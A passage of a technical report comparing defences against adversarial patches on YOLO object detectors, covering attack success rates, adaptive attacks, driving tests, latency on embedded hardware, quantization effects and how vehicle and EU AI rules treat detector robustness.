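The on-demand mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. Real objects usually shrink or slide out of view before they disappear, so AdROD-II treats a sudden disappearance as suspicious. If the object is still missing after three frames, it generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object near the position the tracker predicts. It ignores detections elsewhere, which limits false alarms. Occasional checks with the full group of detectors could catch objects that the tracker never registered.

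### AdROD against other defences

Wu and colleagues compared AdROD-I with other defences on digitally applied patches. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The "Retrained" column is for a YOLOv5 trained on patched stop signs.

| Target and patch | None | LGS | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | Retrained | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 60.2 | 15.3 | 18.0 |
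| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Traffic light, flush | 44.3 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
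| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 28.8 |

AdROD-I came first or second in every row. The retrained detector did slightly better on stop signs but gave people almost no protection, and the square patch succeeded more often against it than against the original. These results give some direct evidence on whether retraining protects classes not attacked during training. It helped somewhat for cars and traffic lights but not for people.

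The comparison may slightly overstate AdROD's performance on stop signs, because Wu and colleagues chose several of its settings using SysAdv as their working example. The results for people and cars are therefore more convincing. Against a different kind of attack, in which a semi-transparent pattern covered the whole sign, AdROD beat the other defences up to an opacity of 30%, but no detector performed well above that.

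For an outdoor test, the team attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the patch had no effect until 12 metres. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% closer than that. AdROD-I cut the patch's success rate over the whole approach to 2.5%, and AdROD-II cut it to 5.8%. Even without AdROD, the detector detected the sign for the first eight metres, so a car with a tracker might have responded in time.

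AdROD did less well on recordings from a third-party vehicle security challenge. The test car drove at 20 kilometres per hour, and its wide-angle camera made the sign smaller in the picture. A patch designed for high-resolution images succeeded in 75.9% of frames against the undefended detector, 31.0% against AdROD-I and 34.5% against AdROD-II. For a low-resolution patch, the rates were 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%.

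These are large reductions, but the sign was still hidden in roughly a quarter to a third of frames, many times the rate in the team's own outdoor test. The sample was probably small, because the three high-resolution rates correspond exactly to 22, 9 and 10 frames out of 29, which would be about three seconds of video at the camera's 10 frames per second.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

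The accuracy a defence recovers is weak evidence of robustness unless it is measured under an adaptive attack, and filters make such attacks easy to get wrong. SAC marks a pixel as part of a patch if its probability exceeds 0.5, so changing the probability from 0.70 to 0.69 does not change the mask. The gradient through this step is therefore zero, and an ordinary gradient attack cannot use it to work out how to fool the segmenter. The rounding in JPEG compression causes the same problem. An evaluator who overlooks this would mistake a failed attack for a robust defence.

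Liu and colleagues worked around this when they tested JPEG compression, smoothing and LGS. They ran the filter on the image but calculated the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged. For SAC, they ignored the thresholds in the gradient calculation. These approximations are crude, but they give the attacker a useful direction for changing the image.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, while PAD resisted them well. They attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of Segment Anything, which makes it hard to optimise a patch through the whole system. A better optimisation method could remove that obstacle. Their explanation for Jedi is more encouraging, because a patch that becomes less disordered to escape Jedi also becomes less effective against the detector. The smooth SysAdv patch fits this account, since it lost about half of its success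 rate even without a defence.

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against an adaptive attacker who could not predict the defence's random numbers, but could use its generator to produce sample detectors and optimise one patch against all of them. With two sample detectors at each step, the patch succeeded in 25.7% of images against AdROD-I, compared with 19.5% for a patch built without knowledge of the defence.

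With ten sample detectors, the rate fell to 15.3%. That patch was also weak against the undefended detector, at 22.2% instead of 72.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single patch can hardly hide an object from so many different detectors. But the attack may have needed more steps or better settings, so a stronger attack might exceed 25.7%, the best result so far. They also tried to make the sample detectors agree with one another so that AdROD-I would not notice the attacked object, but this made the patch less effective at every setting they tried. They did not test an attack designed around the trigger of AdROD-II, such as one that hides a sign from its first appearance.

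### Simulated stops

The last test used a driving simulator to measure whether a car would stop at a stop sign with a SysAdv patch. The car approached at 20 to 40 kilometres per hour and sampled its camera 20 times a second. It began to brake once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them in a row.

Without an attack, the car always stopped before the line, with or without AdROD. Under attack, the undefended car did much worse as its speed increased. With either mode of AdROD, the car never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 kilometres per hour. At 40, it still missed none with AdROD-I, but it occasionally missed one with AdROD-II because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track. When Wu and colleagues reduced the checks to between 5 and 10 a second, as might happen on a busy computer, the car missed more stops at 40 kilometres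 per hour with AdROD-II but still none with AdROD-I.

Imperfect protection was enough partly because the car needed only three detections to brake, so a defence that recovered the sign in most frames would usually trigger the brakes. The same rule would make the car brake for a false sign that appeared in three frames, and AdROD is not designed to prevent this.

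## Computing, updating and approval limits in deployed systems

Wu and colleagues report that a small YOLO model processes 66.9 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, or about one every 15 milliseconds. They give the running times of AdROD and the defences they compared it with as multiples of that figure. The table converts the multiples to milliseconds and adds the distance a car covers in each time at 40 kilometres per hour, or 11.1 metres per second.

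| Set-up | Multiple | Time per frame | Distance covered | Within 100 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO alone, ordinary or retrained | 1.0 | 15 ms | 0.2 m | Yes |
| AdROD-II, no attack | 1.03 | 15 ms | 0.2 m | Yes |
| Gradient smoothing (LGS) | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.2 m | Yes |
| AdROD-II, average under attack | 5.08 | 76 ms | 0.8 m | Yes |
| SAC | 5.6 | 84 ms | 0.9 m | Yes |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 100 ms | 1.1 m | Borderline |
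| AdROD-I, ten detectors on every frame | 13.1 | 196 ms | 2.2 m | No |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1,444 ms | 16 m | No |

The 100-millisecond deadline for perception comes from a 2018 study by Lin and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite as representative. ObjectSeeker exceeds this deadline by more than a second. In that time the car travels 16 metres, more than the roughly 10 metres it needs to stop from this speed under hard braking.

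### How far to trust the time budget

The conversion is approximate. Wu and colleagues report that AdROD-II runs at 68.7 frames per second without an attack, faster than the plain detector, even though it does slightly more work. Their frame rates for AdROD all imply that the plain detector takes about 14.1 milliseconds, not 15. Using 14.1 milliseconds, JPEG compression would take 95 milliseconds and meet the deadline.

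The device is a larger source of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues tie only AdROD's own frame rates to the Xavier. They name no device for the other defences and treat the multiples as valid on any hardware. That is doubtful for JPEG compression, which runs on the main processor while the detector runs on the graphics processor. For example, if a desktop computer needs 5 milliseconds for detection and 28.5 for compression, the total is 6.7 times the detection time. On a small computer where detection takes three times as long and compression twice as long, the multiple falls to 4.8. Zheng and colleagues also ranked the defences differently. SAC was the fastest in their comparison, which included LGS, whereas Wu and colleagues found LGS five times as fast as SAC. A manufacturer therefore has to time each defence on its own hardware.

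AdROD-II's average of 76 milliseconds per frame does not guarantee that it will process the hardest frames on time. It takes 1.21k + 1.03 times as long as the plain detector, where k is the number of detectors it generates before it finds the missing object. A frame takes 88 milliseconds with four detectors and 106 with five. If AdROD-II needs all ten, the frame takes 196 milliseconds, as long as with AdROD-I.

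Waiting one frame instead of three before activating the defence cut the attack success rate in the outdoor test from 5.8% to 3.3%. It would also require more computing, because almost every momentary gap in detection then switched the defence on.

Most self-driving cars have several cameras. If one processor handled six cameras in turn, detection would take 90 milliseconds without a defense, 99 with LGS and about 500 with SAC. Processing the images together would save some time, but probably not enough for SAC to run in real time.

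A defence that misses the deadline can still be useful. AdROD-I missed no stops in the simulated test even at five checks a second, about the rate it reaches on the Xavier. Wu and colleagues lowered the check rate but describe no added delay between a frame and its result, so the test was somewhat lenient. It also used stop signs, which are visible for several seconds, whereas a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may be visible for less than a second.

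*PatchBlock* (2026), a patch defence for small devices, filters images on the main processor and leaves the graphics processor to the detector. Its developers cut the slowest calculation from about 250 milliseconds per image to 60 on a laptop. They also process two to four images at a time to keep both processors busy, which increases the number of images processed per second but delays each one. At 30 frames per second, the first image in a batch of four waits 100 milliseconds before filtering begins. That delay would hardly matter when indexing recorded video for search, but it would use up a car's whole deadline.

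### Memory, power and heat

A defence also has to fit in memory beside the detector and everything else the device runs. AdROD's compact generator takes about 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, compared with about 2.5 gigabytes for a standard one. PAD and the diffusion defences add a second network that can be much larger than the detector.

Energy use grows with computing time. If a camera's processor draws 20 watts while busy and analyses five frames per second, plain detection at 15 milliseconds per frame would average 1.5 watts. AdROD-I, at 196 milliseconds per frame, would keep the processor busy almost constantly and average nearly 20 watts. A car can supply that easily, but a roadside camera's battery and small solar panel may not.

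The extra power turns into heat, which is hard to remove from a sealed housing in the sun. Processors slow down when they get too hot. If the processor slowed by 20%, SAC would take 105 milliseconds instead of 84 and miss the deadline. A short test on a cool desk would not reveal this, so timing tests should run in the hottest conditions the product has to withstand and continue until the temperature stops rising.

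### What conversion does to a detector and its defence

Developers usually convert a trained detector before installing it. TensorRT, Nvidia's conversion software, compiles the network for a particular graphics processor and can store its numbers with 16 or 8 bits instead of 32. The 8-bit version replaces each value x with a whole number,

q = round(x / s) + z,

where s is the step between neighbouring levels and z is the level that represents zero. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so a block of numbers that share one step must divide its whole range into 255 steps.

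Quantizing a detector to 8 bits can disable it. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of cameras that measure cucumbers, found that an 8-bit detector without non-maximum suppression (NMS) returned no detections. The model put box coordinates and confidence scores in the same output block, so they shared one rounding step. If the coordinates run from 0 to 640, the step is about 2.5, and every confidence score rounds to 0 because none is above 1. Choosing better sample images to set the range would not help, because the range must still cover the coordinates.

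*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) reports that YOLO26, which also has a head without NMS, has nearly the same mAP after conversion to 8-bit form. Both results can be right if some export software stores the scores separately or with more bits. The developer has to test the exported file because the original model's accuracy does not show whether the conversion worked.

Most measurements of robustness after conversion concern natural disturbances. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) tested five sizes of YOLO12 and found that 8-bit TensorRT models ran about 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast as the unconverted models. Random noise cut the smallest 8-bit model's mAP by more than 59%, but not all of that loss came from conversion, because noise also harmed the unconverted models. Setting the 8-bit ranges with a mixture of clean and degraded images made the largest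 model more robust to noise but did not consistently help the smaller ones.

*CrowdCC* (2026) isolated the effect of conversion more clearly, using models that count people in crowds. For 104 combinations of model and dataset, it compared the accuracy lost on corrupted images before and after conversion. The loss typically changed by 0.04 percentage points with 16 bits and 1.91 with 8 bits. The 8-bit version was more robust than the original in 60 cases and less robust in 44. Some 8-bit models also ran slower, because TensorRT inserted extra steps to convert data between layers. Converting to 16 bits therefore looks fairly safe, but the effect of converting to 8 bits is hard to predict.

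Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the damage from reducing numerical precision even further. In *Recti-Q* (2026), image classifiers converted to 4 bits appeared to perform well on standard images, but one lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on sketches.

The evidence on deliberate attacks comes from models other than YOLO, and it suggests that conversion to lower precision offers little protection. *AERIAL* (2026) attacked networks that classify brain signals. One network's accuracy was 22.57% under an attack built on the 8-bit version and 22.78% under one built on the 32-bit original, so an attacker with the original would gain little from obtaining the converted file. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that patches built on 32-bit image classifiers still succeeded more than 70% of the time on average when the models used only 2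 bits. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that such patches also transferred to low-precision classifiers with other architectures.

None of these studies retrained a YOLO detector on attacked images, converted it to 8-bit precision and then attacked it again. A manufacturer that relies on retraining needs this test, because rounding could weaken the protection without much changing the detector's accuracy on unattacked images.

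AdROD changes the detector's weights on every frame, but conversion to a compiled network normally fixes them. Engineers would need a compiled version that accepts new weights while running, which might run more slowly. Rounding weights to 8 bits could also erase some of the variation between detectors. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the 8-bit step is 0.0078, so a change of 0.003 would leave about six in ten weights at the same rounded value.

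Converting the detector does not speed up a filter that runs on the main processor. If conversion made the detector three times as fast, JPEG compression would still take 85 milliseconds, and the total would fall only from 100 to 90 milliseconds.

### Why retraining takes more than a training run

Retraining requires the detector's weights and a large set of labelled images. A car maker that buys a camera with closed detection software may have neither, in which case only the supplier can retrain the detector. The car maker can require retraining by contract, but a supplier that sells the same camera to several brands may face different demands from each.

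Hardening a detector can take substantial computing. Wang and colleagues used a workstation with eight powerful graphics cards to harden detectors against latency attacks. Their method restarts from the original weights each time it adjusts the attacked area. Because the limit on false boxes depends on the hardware, a manufacturer with three generations of on-board computer might need three hardened models.

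Each new model then needs regression tests to check that the update has not broken something that used to work. In tests by Wu and colleagues, training YOLOv5 on images of people with adversarial patches lowered its recall on ordinary COCO images from 0.515 to 0.499, or 160 more missed objects in every 10,000. The average does not show whether these extra misses are scattered harmlessly or include many of the cyclists at night, so the manufacturer has to compare the old and new models by class, distance, weather and lighting. It also has to recheck the confidence threshold and the tracker, because engineers tuned both to the old model's scores.

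Manufacturers usually release updates in stages so that a fault affects few vehicles at first. Suppose a company with 100,000 cars updates 1% of them in the first week and another 9% in the second. The other 90,000 keep the old detector and its weakness for at least two weeks. A faster release would shorten that period but spread any fault in the new model more widely.

An old surveillance camera whose maker no longer issues software will keep the same detector until the owner replaces the camera. If the camera only sends video and a server does the detection, one new model on the server protects every camera connected to it. Changing the detector's design is harder than changing its weights. Wang and colleagues note that removing non-maximum suppression means changing all the older device software that depends on it.

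### What the rules require of vehicles

None of the main rules and standards states how much accuracy a detector must keep under attack.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of vehicles | Applies in the EU to new types since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024 | None |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | Applies in the EU to all new types since July 2024, with later dates for some vehicles | None |
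| UN rules on automated driving | Cars that drive themselves | Expected in force in January 2027 | No single pass mark |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicle safety | Published, voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, including some surveillance | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |

Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers update approved features after registration. It began applying to new complete vehicles of this kind in July 2026 and will apply to vehicles built in several stages from July 2029. The first two dates come from *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

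UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes approval depend on how a manufacturer manages risk. The manufacturer must assess threats, including those from suppliers, test its countermeasures, and monitor for new attacks until the last vehicle of that type is no longer in use. It must address serious weaknesses within a "reasonable timeframe" and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protection the manufacturer documented, rather than testing every car against a standard set of adversarial patches.

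It is debatable whether a sticker on a public sign counts as a cyber threat. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting electrical or electronic components, and the sticker does not touch any of them. Most of the listed threats concern servers, communications, updates and connected devices, though one entry mentions interference with sensors. But manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and published attacks on real cars make it hard to argue that stickers are irrelevant.

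ISO 21448 does not clearly fill this gap. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera misreading a dirty sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends vehicle safety methods to AI and leaves each developer to set and justify its own targets. Neither document binds a manufacturer unless a law or contract refers to it. Regulation 155 mentions the earlier edition of ISO 21448 only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know.

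Regulation 156 affects how quickly a manufacturer can deploy a defence. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects an existing approval, including updates installed by cable in a workshop. A retrained detector that feeds automatic braking could need an extension of the braking approval. Adding a filter in front of the detector changes the same function, so it must be assessed too. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any change that affects cybersecurity, and the authority can then demand more tests.

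In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a lighter approval process (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Authorities would examine how a company manages its data, training, testing and monitoring, and would not have to re-approve each new version of a model, so manufacturers could release a hardened detector sooner. The proposal avoids product-specific AI tests, so outsiders would still lack a common measure of how well the detector withstands attacks.

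New UN rules for fully automated driving, which countries voted for in June 2026, are close to taking effect. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives parties to the underlying treaty six months from 30 July to object, and more than a fifth would have to do so to block the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules rely more on company processes, monitoring and a safety case than on fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

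An automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). This standard could matter for adversarial patches, because most drivers would still recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it. A manufacturer whose car missed such a sign would struggle to defend its safety case. But the standard does not specify which patches to test or how often the car may fail.

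The new rules also exclude driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Most cars that read signs today use these systems. The United States takes part under a separate agreement and would have to write the rules into its own law before they bound anyone there, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

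### What the rules require of surveillance systems

The UN vehicle regulations do not apply to surveillance cameras. The most relevant rule for them is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article lists inputs designed to make a model err among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It is the only rule in the table that clearly describes adversarial perturbations, but it does not quantify the appropriate level.

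Many YOLO cameras will fall outside Article 15. The high-risk list includes systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. A camera that only detects a person inside a fence and raises an alarm does not identify anyone, so it would probably not be high-risk on that ground. Article 15 mostly does not apply to vehicles either, because the Act leaves them to vehicle approval law. Future EU rules on vehicle approval must take the Act's requirements into account.

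An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed obligations under the EU AI Act (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay gives providers time to prepare and standards bodies time to finish technical standards. Providers that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). If a measurable robustness test emerges in Europe, it will probably come from these standards.

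### Comparing the three kinds of defence

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score 30 defences for autonomous systems on speed, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource use. These criteria leave out how easily a manufacturer can install, update and re-approve a defence. The table adds these factors, with figures from Wu and colleagues. Recall is for ordinary COCO images, where the plain detector scored 0.515.

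| Limit | Retraining | Preprocessing (LGS, SAC, JPEG) | On-demand defence (AdROD-II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time compared with plain YOLO | 1.0× | 1.1× to 6.7× | 1.03× normally, 5.08× on average under attack, about 13× at worst |
| Access needed | Weights and labelled images | Video before it reaches the detector | Weights, labelled images and the video |
| Recall on ordinary images | 0.499 to 0.503 | 0.436 to 0.513 | Not measured, because COCO has no video |
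| Conversion to 8 bits | Protection needs retesting | Filters on the main processor get no faster | Weights must be able to change on every frame |
| When the detector changes | Repeat the training | Keep the filter and retest | Train a new generator |
| Vehicle approval | Assess the update | Assess the update | Assess the update, including its slowest frames |

Retraining is the easiest of the three defences to run, but it is the hardest to arrange when a supplier controls the model. Only preprocessing can be added to a closed detector by a manufacturer, who must be able to access the video before it reaches the detector. This may be impossible in a sealed camera with the detector inside. LGS is fast enough for almost any device but lowers recall the most, equivalent to 790 more missed objects per 10,000.

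A manufacturer could install a temporary filter while it retrains the detector. It would then have to validate the system twice, first with the filter and the old detector, and again with the new detector and no filter.
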